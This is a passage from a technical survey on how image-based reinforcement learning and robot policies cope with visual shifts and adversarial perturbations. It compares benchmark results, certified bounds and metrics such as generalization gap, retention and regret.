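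VIGOR had the highest average return in both sets of tasks. On the simulated bodies it scored 778, compared with 752 for SRM, the next best, and 599 for TD-MPC2, the planning method it builds on. With the robot arm it scored 132, compared with 92 for SRM and 40 for TD-MPC2, but the arm results were very uneven. Discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores lowers VIGOR's average from 132 to 59, so a minority of tasks and conditions must account for much of its lead.

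The other methods ranked differently on the two sets of tasks. On the simulated bodies, SimGRL, another method designed to resist visual change, came fourth with 710, ahead of the general-purpose planning method DreamerV3 with 635. With the robot arm, DreamerV3 scored 64 and SimGRL scored 40, about the same as TD-MPC2, which has no special protection against visual change.

The type of change matters at least as much as the method in all of these studies, and no single order of types holds across them. Colour changes were the mildest in *The Distracting Control Suite*, but they ruined VRL3 and most of the PPO policies in *KAGE-Bench*. New backgrounds did the most damage in *The Distracting Control Suite* but barely affected OpenVLA-OFT. No method in the RL-ViGen reanalysis lost the least under every type of change. VIGOR's lead is an average over seven types, which can hide a weakness to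 one of them. SRM came second in both sets of tasks, but on the robot-hand tasks in RL-ViGen it lost 9% of its success after a mild camera change and 81% after a strong one.

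## Worst-case perturbations and how they differ from natural shifts

Unlike a natural shift, a worst-case perturbation is chosen, within a stated limit, to lower a particular policy's return as far as possible. Both can produce the same observation. For example, a tester who sends a robot out at fifty random times of day might encounter glare that hides a kerb, and another who studies the policy might create that glare on purpose. Either result shows that the robot can fail, but only the random trips provide evidence about how often it will.

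### From the average to the minimum

For natural shifts, we averaged the return over renderers and weighted each one by how often it occurs. For the worst case, we look for the lowest return instead:

J_worst(π, B) = min J(π, O), over all renderers O in B

Here B is the set of changes that the tester allows. How often a condition occurs no longer affects the result, so a glare that appears for one minute a year counts as much as ordinary daylight. The worst-case return cannot be higher than the natural average if B contains every renderer that the natural conditions can produce, but it can be higher if some natural conditions lie outside B.

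The minimum also depends on whether the change can vary within an episode. In the earlier example, a robot that has a 1% chance of erring at each step crosses a 100-step bridge 37% of the time, but someone who can choose when to trigger a single error can make it fall every time.

Several measures lie between the average and the minimum. Suppose there are 100 equally likely lighting conditions. Policy A earns 80 in all of them, while policy B earns 100 in 99 of them and 0 in the last.

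| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 80 | 99 |
| Fifth-lowest return | 80 | 100 |
| Average of the five lowest returns | 80 | 80 |
| Lowest return | 80 | 0 |
| Share of conditions with a return of at least 70 | 100% | 99% |

The fifth-lowest return, a quantile, does not reflect policy B's failure. The average of the lowest returns is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. It equals the ordinary average if we include all 100 conditions and the minimum if we include only the worst one. The last row is the basis of probabilistic robustness, which requires an acceptable return in at least a stated share of conditions. Policy B passes if the required share is 99% and fails if it is 99.9%.

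### What the permitted set leaves out

Most research on worst-case perturbations uses an ℓ∞ norm limit, which restricts how much brighter or darker each pixel can become. A typical limit is 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 norm limit instead restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many.

These limits are easy to calculate with, but they fit natural changes poorly. If a tiny camera movement shifts a white ball on a black background sideways by one pixel, the pixels at the ball's edges change by 255. A limit of 15 excludes this change but allows a faint pattern of noise that no real camera would produce. A policy could therefore withstand every perturbation within the limit and still fail after a small knock to the camera.

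Perceptual distance is an alternative designed to match human judgement of how similar two images are. The usual version, LPIPS, passes both images through a neural network trained to recognize images and compares the network's internal activations. It squares the differences, averages them over image positions, and adds up the results from several layers.

### The state-adversarial MDP

Huang and colleagues were the first to show, in 2017, that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input images could make trained Atari policies play badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) later formalized the problem as a state-adversarial MDP.

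A state-adversarial MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added adversary ν. In each state s, the adversary picks a replacement ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), and the policy chooses its action as if ν(s) were the true state. The next state and the reward still depend on s and the action taken. For a policy that acts on images, we can think of ν as replacing the true image with another one. An ordinary POMDP cannot describe this, because it fixes the probability of each observation in advance, whereas the adversary chooses the observation that most harms the particular policy.

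Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary always makes the same replacement in the same state. A fixed policy and a fixed adversary then combine into a single policy, which is the induced state policy again. The lowest value that any adversary can force from state s satisfies

V_worst(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) × Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) × [r + γV_worst(s′)]

The adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which its reward is the policy's loss. In a small problem, we can solve this by guessing a value for every state and applying the equation repeatedly. With images, there are too many states and replacements to list, so attackers have to approximate the solution.

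Finding the best policy for these conditions is harder, and one may not exist. The earlier mirrored-camera example shows why. A robot starts on the left or the right of a space and earns 1 if its single move is towards the middle. Suppose the adversary can show the robot either image, "left" or "right", wherever the robot is.

| Rule | Worst-case return from the left | Worst-case return from the right |
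|---|---|---|
| Trust the image | 0 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 |
| Always go left | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Trusting the image works perfectly without an adversary and is useless with one. Against an adversary, tossing a coin does better than trusting the image whether the agent is on the left or the right, and no deterministic rule does at least as well as the coin on both sides. But no rule is best on both sides, because going right more often helps on the left and hurts on the right.

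In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to prove that this need not hold in a state-adversarial MDP. A random policy can beat every deterministic one, and there may be no stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) that is best from every state. A tester comparing a policy with the best possible one under attack may therefore have to decide first how much each starting state counts. For example, if a robot starts on the left 70% of the time, always going right is the best rule, with an average of 0.7.

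### How much return an adversary can remove

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. It depends on how far a permitted replacement can move the policy's action probabilities. They measure this by total variation distance, which for a list of actions is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the probability of jumping falls from 0.95 to 0.50 and the probability of not jumping rises by the same amount, the distance is 0.45. Let d be the largest such distance over all states and all permitted replacements. Then, from any state,

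lost return ≤ K × d, where K = 2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × R_max

and R_max is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty for one step.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant K is 19,802. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. If any permitted replacement changes the action probabilities by a little over 1%, the bound exceeds 200 and is uninformative. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 11%. The factor (1 − γ)² plays the same role as the T² in the bounds on imitation learning.

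For a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action, as DQN does, d is either 0 or 1. The policy loses nothing if no permitted replacement changes its action in any state, but a single changed action, even in a state the policy hardly ever visits, makes the bound useless. The bound also doesn't allow for harmless changes of action, such as going round the other side of a pillar.

The bound has been more useful for guiding training than for measuring damage. Zhang and colleagues penalized a policy during training for changing its actions in response to permitted replacements of its observations. One result is SA-DQN, a version of DQN that later researchers have often tested.

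### Bounds from above and below

Since nobody can try every permitted perturbation of an image, testers approach the worst-case return from two sides:

certified floor ≤ worst-case return ≤ return under the strongest attack found

If an attack lowers a policy's return from 100 to 60, the worst-case return is at most 60, but it could still be 0 because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted attack can push the return below some value. If that value is 20, the worst-case return lies between 20 and 60, apart from sampling error in measuring each figure.

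The upper end depends on how hard the testers search. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested policies for simulated robots against 2,328 trained attackers each, compared with the 30 to 200 that they describe as typical in earlier work. The attackers came from three families and differed in their training settings. One of the tested policies, trained with a defence called PA-ATLA, controlled a two-legged walking robot and had a normal return of about 5,781. The strongest attacker in each family lowered it to a different level:

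| Attack family | Trained attackers | Return under the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | 600 | 4,701 |
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 3,736 |
| Robust SARSA | 432 | 1,624 |

Someone who used only SA-RL would have concluded that this policy keeps four-fifths of its return, when in fact it can lose nearly three-quarters.

Testers also can't reuse the settings that worked best against another policy. Andam and colleagues listed the most damaging 5% of 432 attacker settings for each of six defences, and the lists had little in common. An attack may therefore do little damage to a new defence only because nobody has tuned it to that defence. Worst-case scores from different studies are also hard to compare, because adding attackers can lower the minimum score but never raise it.

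The choice of summary changed the rankings too. By mean or median return over 432 attackers, the best of five policies was one whose return collapsed under a few attackers. By minimum return, the best was a policy with no such collapse. On the walking robot, the new method of Andam and colleagues beat SA-Reg, a defence of the kind that Zhang and colleagues proposed, when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer. SA-Reg was ahead when they averaged over a larger share, up to 10%. An average over weather conditions can reflect how often each condition occurs, but the share of weak attackers in these averages depends on which settings the researchers tried.

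Such a search takes a lot of computation. Evaluating six defences took about 8,292 processor-hours for each robot, even though the policies received only short lists of joint angles and speeds as input. An image has many more numbers to perturb.

### What a certificate covers

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) guarantees a minimum level of performance under attack. Like several earlier guarantees of this kind, its guarantee applies to a smoothed policy, which adds random noise to every input before it acts. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the noisy inputs look much the same with and without the attack. This limits how much the attack can change the policy's behaviour, and hence its return.

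The calculation is simplest for a task that either succeeds or fails. Let p be the smoothed policy's success rate without an attack, σ the standard deviation of the noise and ε the attacker's ℓ2 budget for the whole episode. Then

success rate under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 90%, the guaranteed success rate is 78% if ε is half of σ, 61% if ε equals σ and 24% if ε is twice σ. Li and colleagues describe the 2021 result by Kumar and colleagues that makes this work for whole episodes. An attacker who adapts to events gains nothing over one who spends the entire budget on a single number at the first step.

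These budgets are tiny for images. A Procgen image has 12,288 numbers. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 25 on the scale from 0 to 255, a budget of σ lets the attacker change one number by 25 in one frame of the entire episode, or every number in that frame by 0.23. Moving a white ball by one pixel in a single frame is far outside the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' framework gives the attacker more freedom because it allows a new perturbation at every step.

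Li and colleagues extend certificates from the average return to a measure that also penalizes variation. For a return X, it is

(1/β) × log E[exp(βX)]

with β below zero. When β is close to zero, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance. As β becomes more negative, it approaches the lowest possible return, so it is another measure between the average and the minimum. In their experiments, training a policy to avoid risk generally raised its certified floor, especially with larger attack budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the floor again because the policies became overly cautious.

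### Small rotations, blur and brightness

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared worst-case perturbations with simple changes to the image, and challenged the view, shared by all the work above, that worst-case perturbations are more dangerous. The paper tested policies trained with a variant of DQN on five Atari games. It generated the worst-case perturbations with a standard method that looks for the smallest change that makes the policy choose a different action. The simple changes, which can be computed without access to the policy, were a slight rotation, blur, a shift of one or two pixels, a change of brightness and contrast, compression artefacts and a change of perspective.

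To compare games with different scoring systems, Korkmaz used a normalized impact:

impact = (normal score − score after the change) / (normal score − lowest score for the game)

An impact of 0 means the policy lost nothing, and 1 means it fell to the lowest score. In Pong, a drop from 21 to −20.8 gives an impact of 41.8/42, or 0.995. The table shows the impact in four of the games, with the perceptual distance from the original image in brackets.

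| Game | Optimized perturbation | Rotation | Blur | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 (0.066) | 1.00 (0.052) | 0.98 (0.167) | 0.97 (0.031) |
| JamesBond | 0.45 (0.262) | 0.64 (0.028) | 0.64 (0.071) | 0.91 (0.011) |
| Pong | 1.00 (0.613) | 0.99 (0.102) | 1.00 (0.035) | 1.00 (0.219) |
| Riverraid | 0.93 (0.271) | 0.94 (0.042) | 0.95 (0.144) | 0.95 (0.215) |

The clearest case is JamesBond, where a change of brightness and contrast did about twice as much damage as the optimized perturbation at less than a twentieth of the perceptual distance. The rotations in these games were between 1.4 and 3 degrees. Across all five games, the six simple changes had a smaller perceptual distance than the optimized perturbation in 27 of 30 comparisons.

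A natural change can't be worse than the worst case if the permitted set includes it. The optimized perturbations aimed to change single actions with as little alteration as possible, and a changed action may not reduce reward, so they were not the worst case in that sense. In JamesBond, a better attack would probably have done more harm. The result therefore shows that the attack in the usual test may be far from the strongest, and that a norm limit may exclude ordinary changes that are just as harmful.

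The simple changes were not fully independent of the policies either. Korkmaz used different strengths in different games. In JamesBond, the change multiplied each pixel value by 0.9 and added 20. In Riverraid, it multiplied each value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which on a scale from 0 to 255 would turn every pixel darker than 115 black. If a tester tries several strengths and keeps the one that lowers the score most, the tester is doing a small search for a worst case, even though each change is natural. An average over strengths fixed in advance would have been a better guide to ordinary conditions.

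The changes are also more noticeable than the distances suggest. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that people can easily see the 3-degree rotation and the larger shift that Korkmaz used in Pong.

### Does training against attacks make natural shifts worse?

Korkmaz also makes a stronger claim, that policies trained to resist optimized perturbations are less robust to natural changes than ordinary policies. One experiment, in BankHeist and Pong, compared ordinary policies with policies trained by two methods for resisting these perturbations, SA-DDQN (a close relative of SA-DQN) and RADIAL, using the same six simple changes at the same strengths as before.

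This comparison can't support the claim. Of its 36 impacts, 32 are at least 0.95, so in nearly every case the policy lost almost all of its performance, however it was trained. The four exceptions all belong to policies trained against attacks. The largest exception is blur in BankHeist, where SA-DDQN had an impact of 0.003, compared with 0.983 for the ordinary policy.

Milder changes provide better evidence because policies can still differ in how well they handle them. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, the policy trained against attacks collapsed, with an impact close to 1, while the ordinary policy lost almost nothing. Korkmaz also reports that ordinary policies were more robust to changes in contrast, rotation and compression artefacts over a wide range of strengths.

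Korkmaz suggests an explanation based on spatial frequency, which measures how finely an image varies from place to place. Optimized perturbations mostly add fine detail, whereas changing the brightness affects broad areas. Training against fine detail might therefore leave a policy more sensitive to broad changes. This would also fit SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, since blur removes fine detail that the policy may have learned to ignore.

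*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) later measured how sharply a policy's action preferences respond to small changes in each image. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this sensitivity varied much more between images in policies trained against attacks. That is consistent with hidden weak points, but the study did not measure how much return the policies lost, so it doesn't replicate the earlier result.

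Sun and colleagues did measure scores when they retested some of the simple changes on DQN and SA-DQN policies. Without these changes, their DQN policy scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

| Change | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
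| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN scored higher in five of the eight comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. In Pong it did far better after the brightness change, the type of change that provides the best evidence for Korkmaz's claim. This doesn't directly contradict the claim, since the games, networks and perturbation strengths may differ. Together, the studies show that training against optimized perturbations often fails to protect a policy from natural changes. They also show that it sometimes makes the policy more fragile, but not that it usually does.

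The retest also included a defence called DMBP, which uses a generative image model and the recent history to reconstruct the original picture before the policy acts. With DMBP, the Pong score was 20 after either the blur or the brightness change. The altered images must therefore have contained nearly everything needed to play well, and almost all of the loss from 21 to −21 was avoidable.

### Edited scenes and awkward opponents

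Some perturbations combine features of worst-case perturbations and natural shifts. Sun and colleagues' attack, SHIFT, uses a generative image model to change what a scene appears to contain. In a driving simulator, one version removed pedestrians from a crossing, and another made the car appear to have already passed the crossing. The altered images are plausible, unlike images with added noise, but the attacker chooses them using the policy's own estimates of return.

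In Freeway, the road-crossing game, Sun and colleagues tested these edits against DP-DQN, another defence that tries to recover the true picture.

| Change to the image | Score | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-limited attack (PGD), up to 15 per pixel | 29.0 | 0.167 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 0.035 |
| SHIFT, keeping close to the true scene | 21.8 | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT, following an imaginary course of events | 10.6 | 0.0175 |

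The version that stays close to the true scene can add or remove a car, yet its perceptual distance is about one-fortieth that of a 1-degree rotation. A car takes up little of the image, so adding or removing one barely changes the perceptual distance, even though the car may be the only thing that matters for the next action. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee that the image still contains the information the policy needs.

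When an edit removes a pedestrian from the image, part of the lost return may be unavoidable, as in dense fog. SHIFT is therefore a good test of whether an attacker could cause a crash, but a poor measure of how well a policy has learned to cope with changed images.

An attacker may also defeat a policy without altering the image. In two-player games, Gleave and colleagues showed in 2019 that a player could learn to beat a well-trained policy by moving in ways the policy had not encountered in training. Every observation was a true record of the game, so no limit on pixels or perceptual distance would have excluded the attack. Under the definitions used here, the opponent's new behaviour is a shift in dynamics rather than a visual shift, as is freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong. It is a worst-case change because the opponent learned it against that policy, but another player might make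 the same moves by chance.

### Keeping the task solvable

When an attack hides essential information, the resulting loss is part avoidable and part unavoidable. To address this, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* to limit how much return an attack can make unattainable, rather than the size of the change.

Let N be the best attainable return without an attack and W the best attainable under the strongest permitted attack. A perturbation is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

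W + α × (N − W)

and this has to hold from every state and for every first action. If N = 100, W = 20 and α = 0.6, the perturbation must leave at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 within reach. A policy that drops from 100 to 30 under such a perturbation has lost 70, and at least 38 of that was avoidable.

The permitted size of the change then varies from place to place. Schott and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker may hide almost everything from the robot, because the robot has time to recover. On the bridge, the same attack would make the crossing impossible, so the limit allows only a weak one.

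In practice, nobody knows N or W for a complicated task. Schott and colleagues replace the best possible policies with a slowly updated copy of the policy in training, and use a neural network to estimate its return under attacks of different strengths. This loses the guarantee, so the figure of 38 would become an estimate. They used the method to train policies for a simulated running robot, with state vectors as input and three seeds. Policies trained against one fixed strength did well at that strength but poorly at others. Training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns at every attack strength they tested, and without an attack.

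### What each kind of test supports

Testing on randomly drawn natural conditions can estimate how often a policy fails, provided that the draws resemble the conditions of use. A robot that fails in 1% of conditions has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, or about 5%, of getting through 299 independent draws without a failure, so a clean record over 299 draws is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. It doesn't rule out a particular glare that makes the robot fail every time, and more draws without a failure would only show that such a glare is rarer.

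A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the permitted set. That is enough to call a robot unsafe under those conditions if somebody may want to sabotage it, but if the robot only has to cope with weather and worn cameras, the next step is to find out how often similar changes occur. The attack also can't show that a better policy would have done well, unless another policy succeeds with the same images or the perturbation provably keeps the task solvable.

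A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. It counts for more if the testers tried many different attackers and tuned them to this policy, but only a certificate rules out attacks they didn't think of. The certificate covers only the smoothed policy and changes within its budget, so a robot with a strong certificate against pixel noise still needs a separate test with its camera slightly out of place.

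## Metrics that compare performance before and after a shift

Any test of changed images gives each policy at least two average scores, J under training conditions and J′ after the shift. The scores may be returns or success rates. There are several ways to combine J and J′, and the choice can change which of two policies looks more robust.

### Five ways to compare two scores

The shifted score, J′, measures how well a policy performs under the new conditions, which is all that matters to someone choosing a robot for a foggy site. But it can't show whether the fog reduced performance, because a policy that succeeds half the time in fog may have succeeded half the time in clear weather too.

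The generalization gap is the number of points lost:

gap = J − J′

Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024) call the gap between a policy's performance before and after a shift the difference metric. Their paper, *Metrics for Assessing Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Environments*, also proposes a ratio and a version in decibels, and compares all three using three learning methods on ten simulated control tasks. The gap depends partly on how well the policy performed before the shift. A policy that succeeded 10% of the time can't lose more than 10 percentage points, and one that learned nothing has a gap of about zero.

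Retention is the share of the original score that remains:

retention = J′ / J

Retention, the score after the shift divided by the score before it, allows for different starting levels, but only if a score of zero means that the policy achieved nothing. If a return falls from −100 to −200, retention is 200%, as if performance had doubled. Decibels have the same problem because they are based on the logarithm of a ratio. Success rates have a true zero, but retention can still hide a large change in risk. A robot whose success rate drops from 99% to 98% retains about 99% of its successes but fails twice as often.

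Chance-corrected retention first subtracts the score of random actions under the same conditions, R before the shift and R′ after it:

chance-corrected retention = (J′ − R′) / (J − R)

A policy at 100% has kept its whole lead over random actions after the shift, and 0% means it does no better than random. Adding the same constant to every score no longer changes the percentage. The metric is unreliable for policies that barely beat random actions before the shift, because it divides by that lead, which is small and uncertain.

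Regret is the distance from the best average score that any policy could still reach with the changed images, written J*′:

regret = J*′ − J′

In the earlier example of dense fog, the gap was 2.0 but the regret was only 1.1, because no policy could have averaged more than 0 in the fog. All policies tested under the same conditions share the same J*′, so regret ranks them in the same order as the shifted score does. Regret also measures how much room for improvement is left, but nobody knows J*′ for a complicated task.

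### A worked example

Suppose a shift lowers policy A's success rate from 90% to 60% and policy B's from 60% to 50%. Random actions succeed 45% of the time both before and after the shift. For the last row of the table, suppose also that the best possible policy would succeed 70% of the time after the shift.

| Metric | Policy A | Policy B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted score | 60% | 50% | A |
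| Generalization gap | 30 points | 10 points | B |
| Retention | 67% | 83% | B |
| Chance-corrected retention | 33% | 33% | Neither |
| Regret | 10 points | 20 points | A |

B's retention of 83% is high only because random actions could have earned 45 of its original 60 points. B led random actions by 15 points before the shift and by 5 afterwards. A's lead fell from 45 points to 15, so both policies lost two-thirds of the advantage over random actions that they had gained through training.

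A is still the right choice for anyone who has to use one of these policies under the shifted conditions. The gap and the two kinds of retention are for other questions, such as whether a training method makes policies less sensitive to a change.

The 33% for B is also less certain than the 33% for A. If each success rate after the shift comes from 200 episodes and we treat the other numbers as exact, the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 48% for A and −13% to 80% for B, so B may have lost nearly everything or rather little.

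### Seven robot models

The same disagreements appear in real results. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on 40 simulated robot-arm tasks. Each model made 200 unperturbed ("clean") attempts and 13,200 perturbed ones, which covered 22 perturbations at three severities each. Only ten of the perturbations are visual, so the last column gives retention for those alone. The others alter the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its movements or the objects in the scene.

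| Model | Clean success | Perturbed success | Gap, in points | Retention | Retention, visual only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 34.3 | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 36.0 | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 35.7 | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 37.6 | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 43.9 | 52.6% | 51.5% |
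| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 | 50.2% | 39.5% |

CogACT and AVA-VLA differ by only one percentage point on the clean tasks (two attempts out of 200), but by almost nine points under perturbation. CogACT does better on every metric. This is expected, because when two policies have nearly the same clean score, the gap, retention and the shifted score will almost always rank them in the same order.

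UniVLA starts much lower, and here the gap and retention rank the models differently. Its gap is smaller than those of AVA-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which would suggest it is more robust, but its retention is the lowest of all. Its shifted score is also the lowest, ten points below AVA-VLA's, but most of that difference comes from its lower starting score. Even if UniVLA had retained the same share as AVA-VLA, it would have reached only 41.3%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the absolute success rates before and after the shift alongside retention.

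The overall average also hides weaknesses on specific kinds of perturbation. On visual perturbations alone, UniVLA's retention is 12 points below that of the next-lowest model, and π0.5 drops from first place to fourth. The average weights all 22 perturbations equally, so the last column is more useful to readers mainly concerned with cameras.

Chen and colleagues do not report a score for random actions. An arm moving at random would presumably almost never put a bowl on a plate, so correcting for chance would change little here. The correction matters far more in games, where random play can earn many points.

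### Floors and ceilings

Five of the seven models have clean success rates between 94% and 97%. When scores bunch near the maximum like this, which is called a ceiling effect, a test can't distinguish the policies well and can also hide damage. For example, a robot that used to set a bowl down in the middle of the plate may, after a slight shift, set it down near the rim. It still succeeds every time, although a little more error would make it fail.

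Scores also have a floor, such as −21 in Pong. At the strongest motion blur setting, which smears the image over 15 pixels, the success rate fell to 0.5% for π0.5, 2% for OpenVLA-OFT and 1% for UniVLA. UniVLA had the smallest gap of the three, 78 points, because it started lowest. At the mildest setting, a blur of 5 pixels, π0.5 still succeeded 65% of the time and UniVLA 4%, a difference of 61 points that is not visible at the strongest setting.

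Comparisons between training methods are especially misleading when scores hit the metric's floor. If every policy fails completely, the test shows that the shift is severe but not that the methods are equally fragile. Testers can avoid this by including shift severities at which scores differ.

### Return or task success

Return and success rate can respond very differently to the same change. In *KAGE-Bench*, removing colour from the image shortened the distance covered by about an eighth but reduced the success rate almost to zero. Success rate ignores partial progress, while return depends on the weights chosen for its parts. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska contrast this with control engineering, where people judge a controller by several separate quantities, including error, stability and how far it overshoots the target.

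A policy can earn a high return without doing the intended task. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her, but she also earns points for punching monkeys and picking up fruit. Blüml and colleagues note that trained policies put fighting ahead of rescuing the joey. If such a policy's return stayed the same after a shift, that would show that it can still find and punch monkeys, but it would be little evidence that it can rescue the joey.

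It makes sense to report both success rate and return when they are available. A drop in success rate with a steady return suggests that the policy is narrowly missing the goal or that the success threshold is strict. If only the return falls, the policy may be taking longer or incurring more penalties along the way.

### When the task itself becomes harder

A lower score after a shift may mean that the policy handles the new images badly, or that nobody could do as well with them. With J* for the best attainable score before the shift, the gap splits as follows:

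gap = (J* − J*′) + regret after − regret before

The term in brackets is the fall in the best attainable performance. Suppose that the best attainable success rate falls from 100% to 70%. For policy A, the formula gives 30 + 10 − 10 = 30. A is as far from the best possible policy after the shift as before, so the harder task can account for its whole drop. For policy B, the formula gives 30 + 20 − 40 = 10. B's drop is small largely because B was already doing poorly and had less performance to lose when the task became harder.

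Since J*′ is unknown, testers have to approximate it. They can train a new policy on the changed images, as Witty and colleagues did for the altered boards in Amidar. The new policy's score is a lower bound on J*′, because a better policy may exist. Testers could also use the best possible score of a policy that sees the latent state directly. This is an upper bound, but reaching it may require information that the image doesn't contain, as with the pedestrian hidden behind a vehicle.

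A policy trained for the new conditions can also reach a level of performance there that no single policy could reach in both the old and new conditions, as with the mirrored camera. If regret is measured against that policy, the failure counts as avoidable, even though a policy that sees only one image at a time cannot avoid it in both settings.

### Altered Atari games

Human performance is another possible reference. HackAtari, software by Blüml and colleagues, changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory while they run. To freeze the opponent in Pong, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and resets the opponent to its previous height whenever the ball is moving toward the policy's side. It offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. The tests described earlier used 32 of these variations, mostly simplifications, in 17 games.

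The policies that worked from pixels were trained with PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three variants of DQN. Other policies received the positions or outlines of the objects in the scene. Nearly all of them had trained for 200 million frames on the original version of a single game, and each score comes from 30 episodes.

The paper measures change as chance-corrected retention minus 1, so a policy that falls to the level of random play scores −100%. The percentages in brackets in the table are chance-corrected retention, calculated from the published scores.

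| Game and change | Random play | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes while the ball approaches the player | −20.6 → −20.6 | 19 → −15 (14%) | 9 → 6 (90%) | −15.2 → −12.2 (155%) |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 1.3 → 1.0 | 123 → 4 (2%) | 303 → 76 (25%) | 8.4 → 10.3 (132%) |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 0 → 0.5 | 27 → 0 (−2%) | 33 → 35 (104%) | 17.7 → 35.8 (199%) |
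| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 0 → 0 | 9,669 → 19 (0%) | 6,244 → 0 (0%) | 460 → 2,431 (529%) |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 138 → 126 | 4,173 → 475 (9%) | 11,514 → 8,252 (71%) | 238 → 287 (161%) |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 244 → 202 | 4,232 → 602 (10%) | 3,652 → 631 (13%) | 997 → 674 (63%) |

The shift in the Breakout row is purely visual, since only two colours change. DQN lost almost all of its score and IMPALA lost three-quarters. A PPO policy that received black-and-white masks of the objects scored 259 before the change and 256 after it, while an ordinary PPO policy fell from 391 to 4. Masks help less reliably when the rules or the layout change. A policy with masks fell only from 19 to 12 in Pong with the frozen opponent, but one with masks scored 0 in Freeway with stationary cars.

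To combine games, Blüml and colleagues use a human-normalized score:

normalized score = (policy's score − random score) / |expert's score − random score|

A value of 1 means the policy plays as well as professional game testers. In Pong, DQN's score fell from about 1.12 to 0.16 when the game was altered. Across all the games, scores dropped significantly for every kind of policy. The readable decision trees that had revealed the shortcut in Pong dropped the least, by about 20%. IMPALA's average stayed above 1 even on the altered games.

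These averages need some care because the testers played only the original games, and changing a game can change what a point is worth. In one variation of Asterix, Obelix replaces the main character, and random play earns 2,063 points instead of 219. M-DQN, a relative of DQN, fell from 5,116 points to 4,594. Its plain retention is 90%, but only 52% when corrected for chance.

Even the corrected figure overstates how well M-DQN copes with the change, because it compares points from two versions of the game that score differently. Human players in the study scored 1,358 points before the same change and 20,384 after it. If we rescale each version separately so that random play scores 0 and the human players score 1, M-DQN falls from 4.3 to 0.14. When a shift alters the scoring, each score needs a reference from the same version of the game.

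### What the human scores can settle

The people in the table took part in the online study described earlier. Of the 160 who completed it, Blüml and colleagues kept 128 (134 according to one passage of the paper), excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person received £7 plus a bonus of up to £3. Average scores fell in only two games, Ms. Pac-Man and BankHeist.

In BankHeist, the alteration replaces two of the banks with police cars, so it doesn't obviously simplify the game. The game was still playable, as the average human score fell only from 269 to 242, but all five kinds of pixel-based policy with results scored 0.

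Human scores also put a lower limit on regret. In Kangaroo without enemies, people averaged 2,431 points and no pixel-based policy averaged more than 81. The best attainable score is at least about as high as the human average, so each of these policies had a regret of at least about 2,350 points. This is strong evidence that they had not learned to climb to the joey.

But it doesn't explain the whole gap. DQN lost 9,650 points, and based on the human scores, only about 2,400 of them were avoidable. Removing the monkeys makes the game safer, but it also removes the many points earned by punching them, so the old score of 9,669 may be out of reach for anyone.

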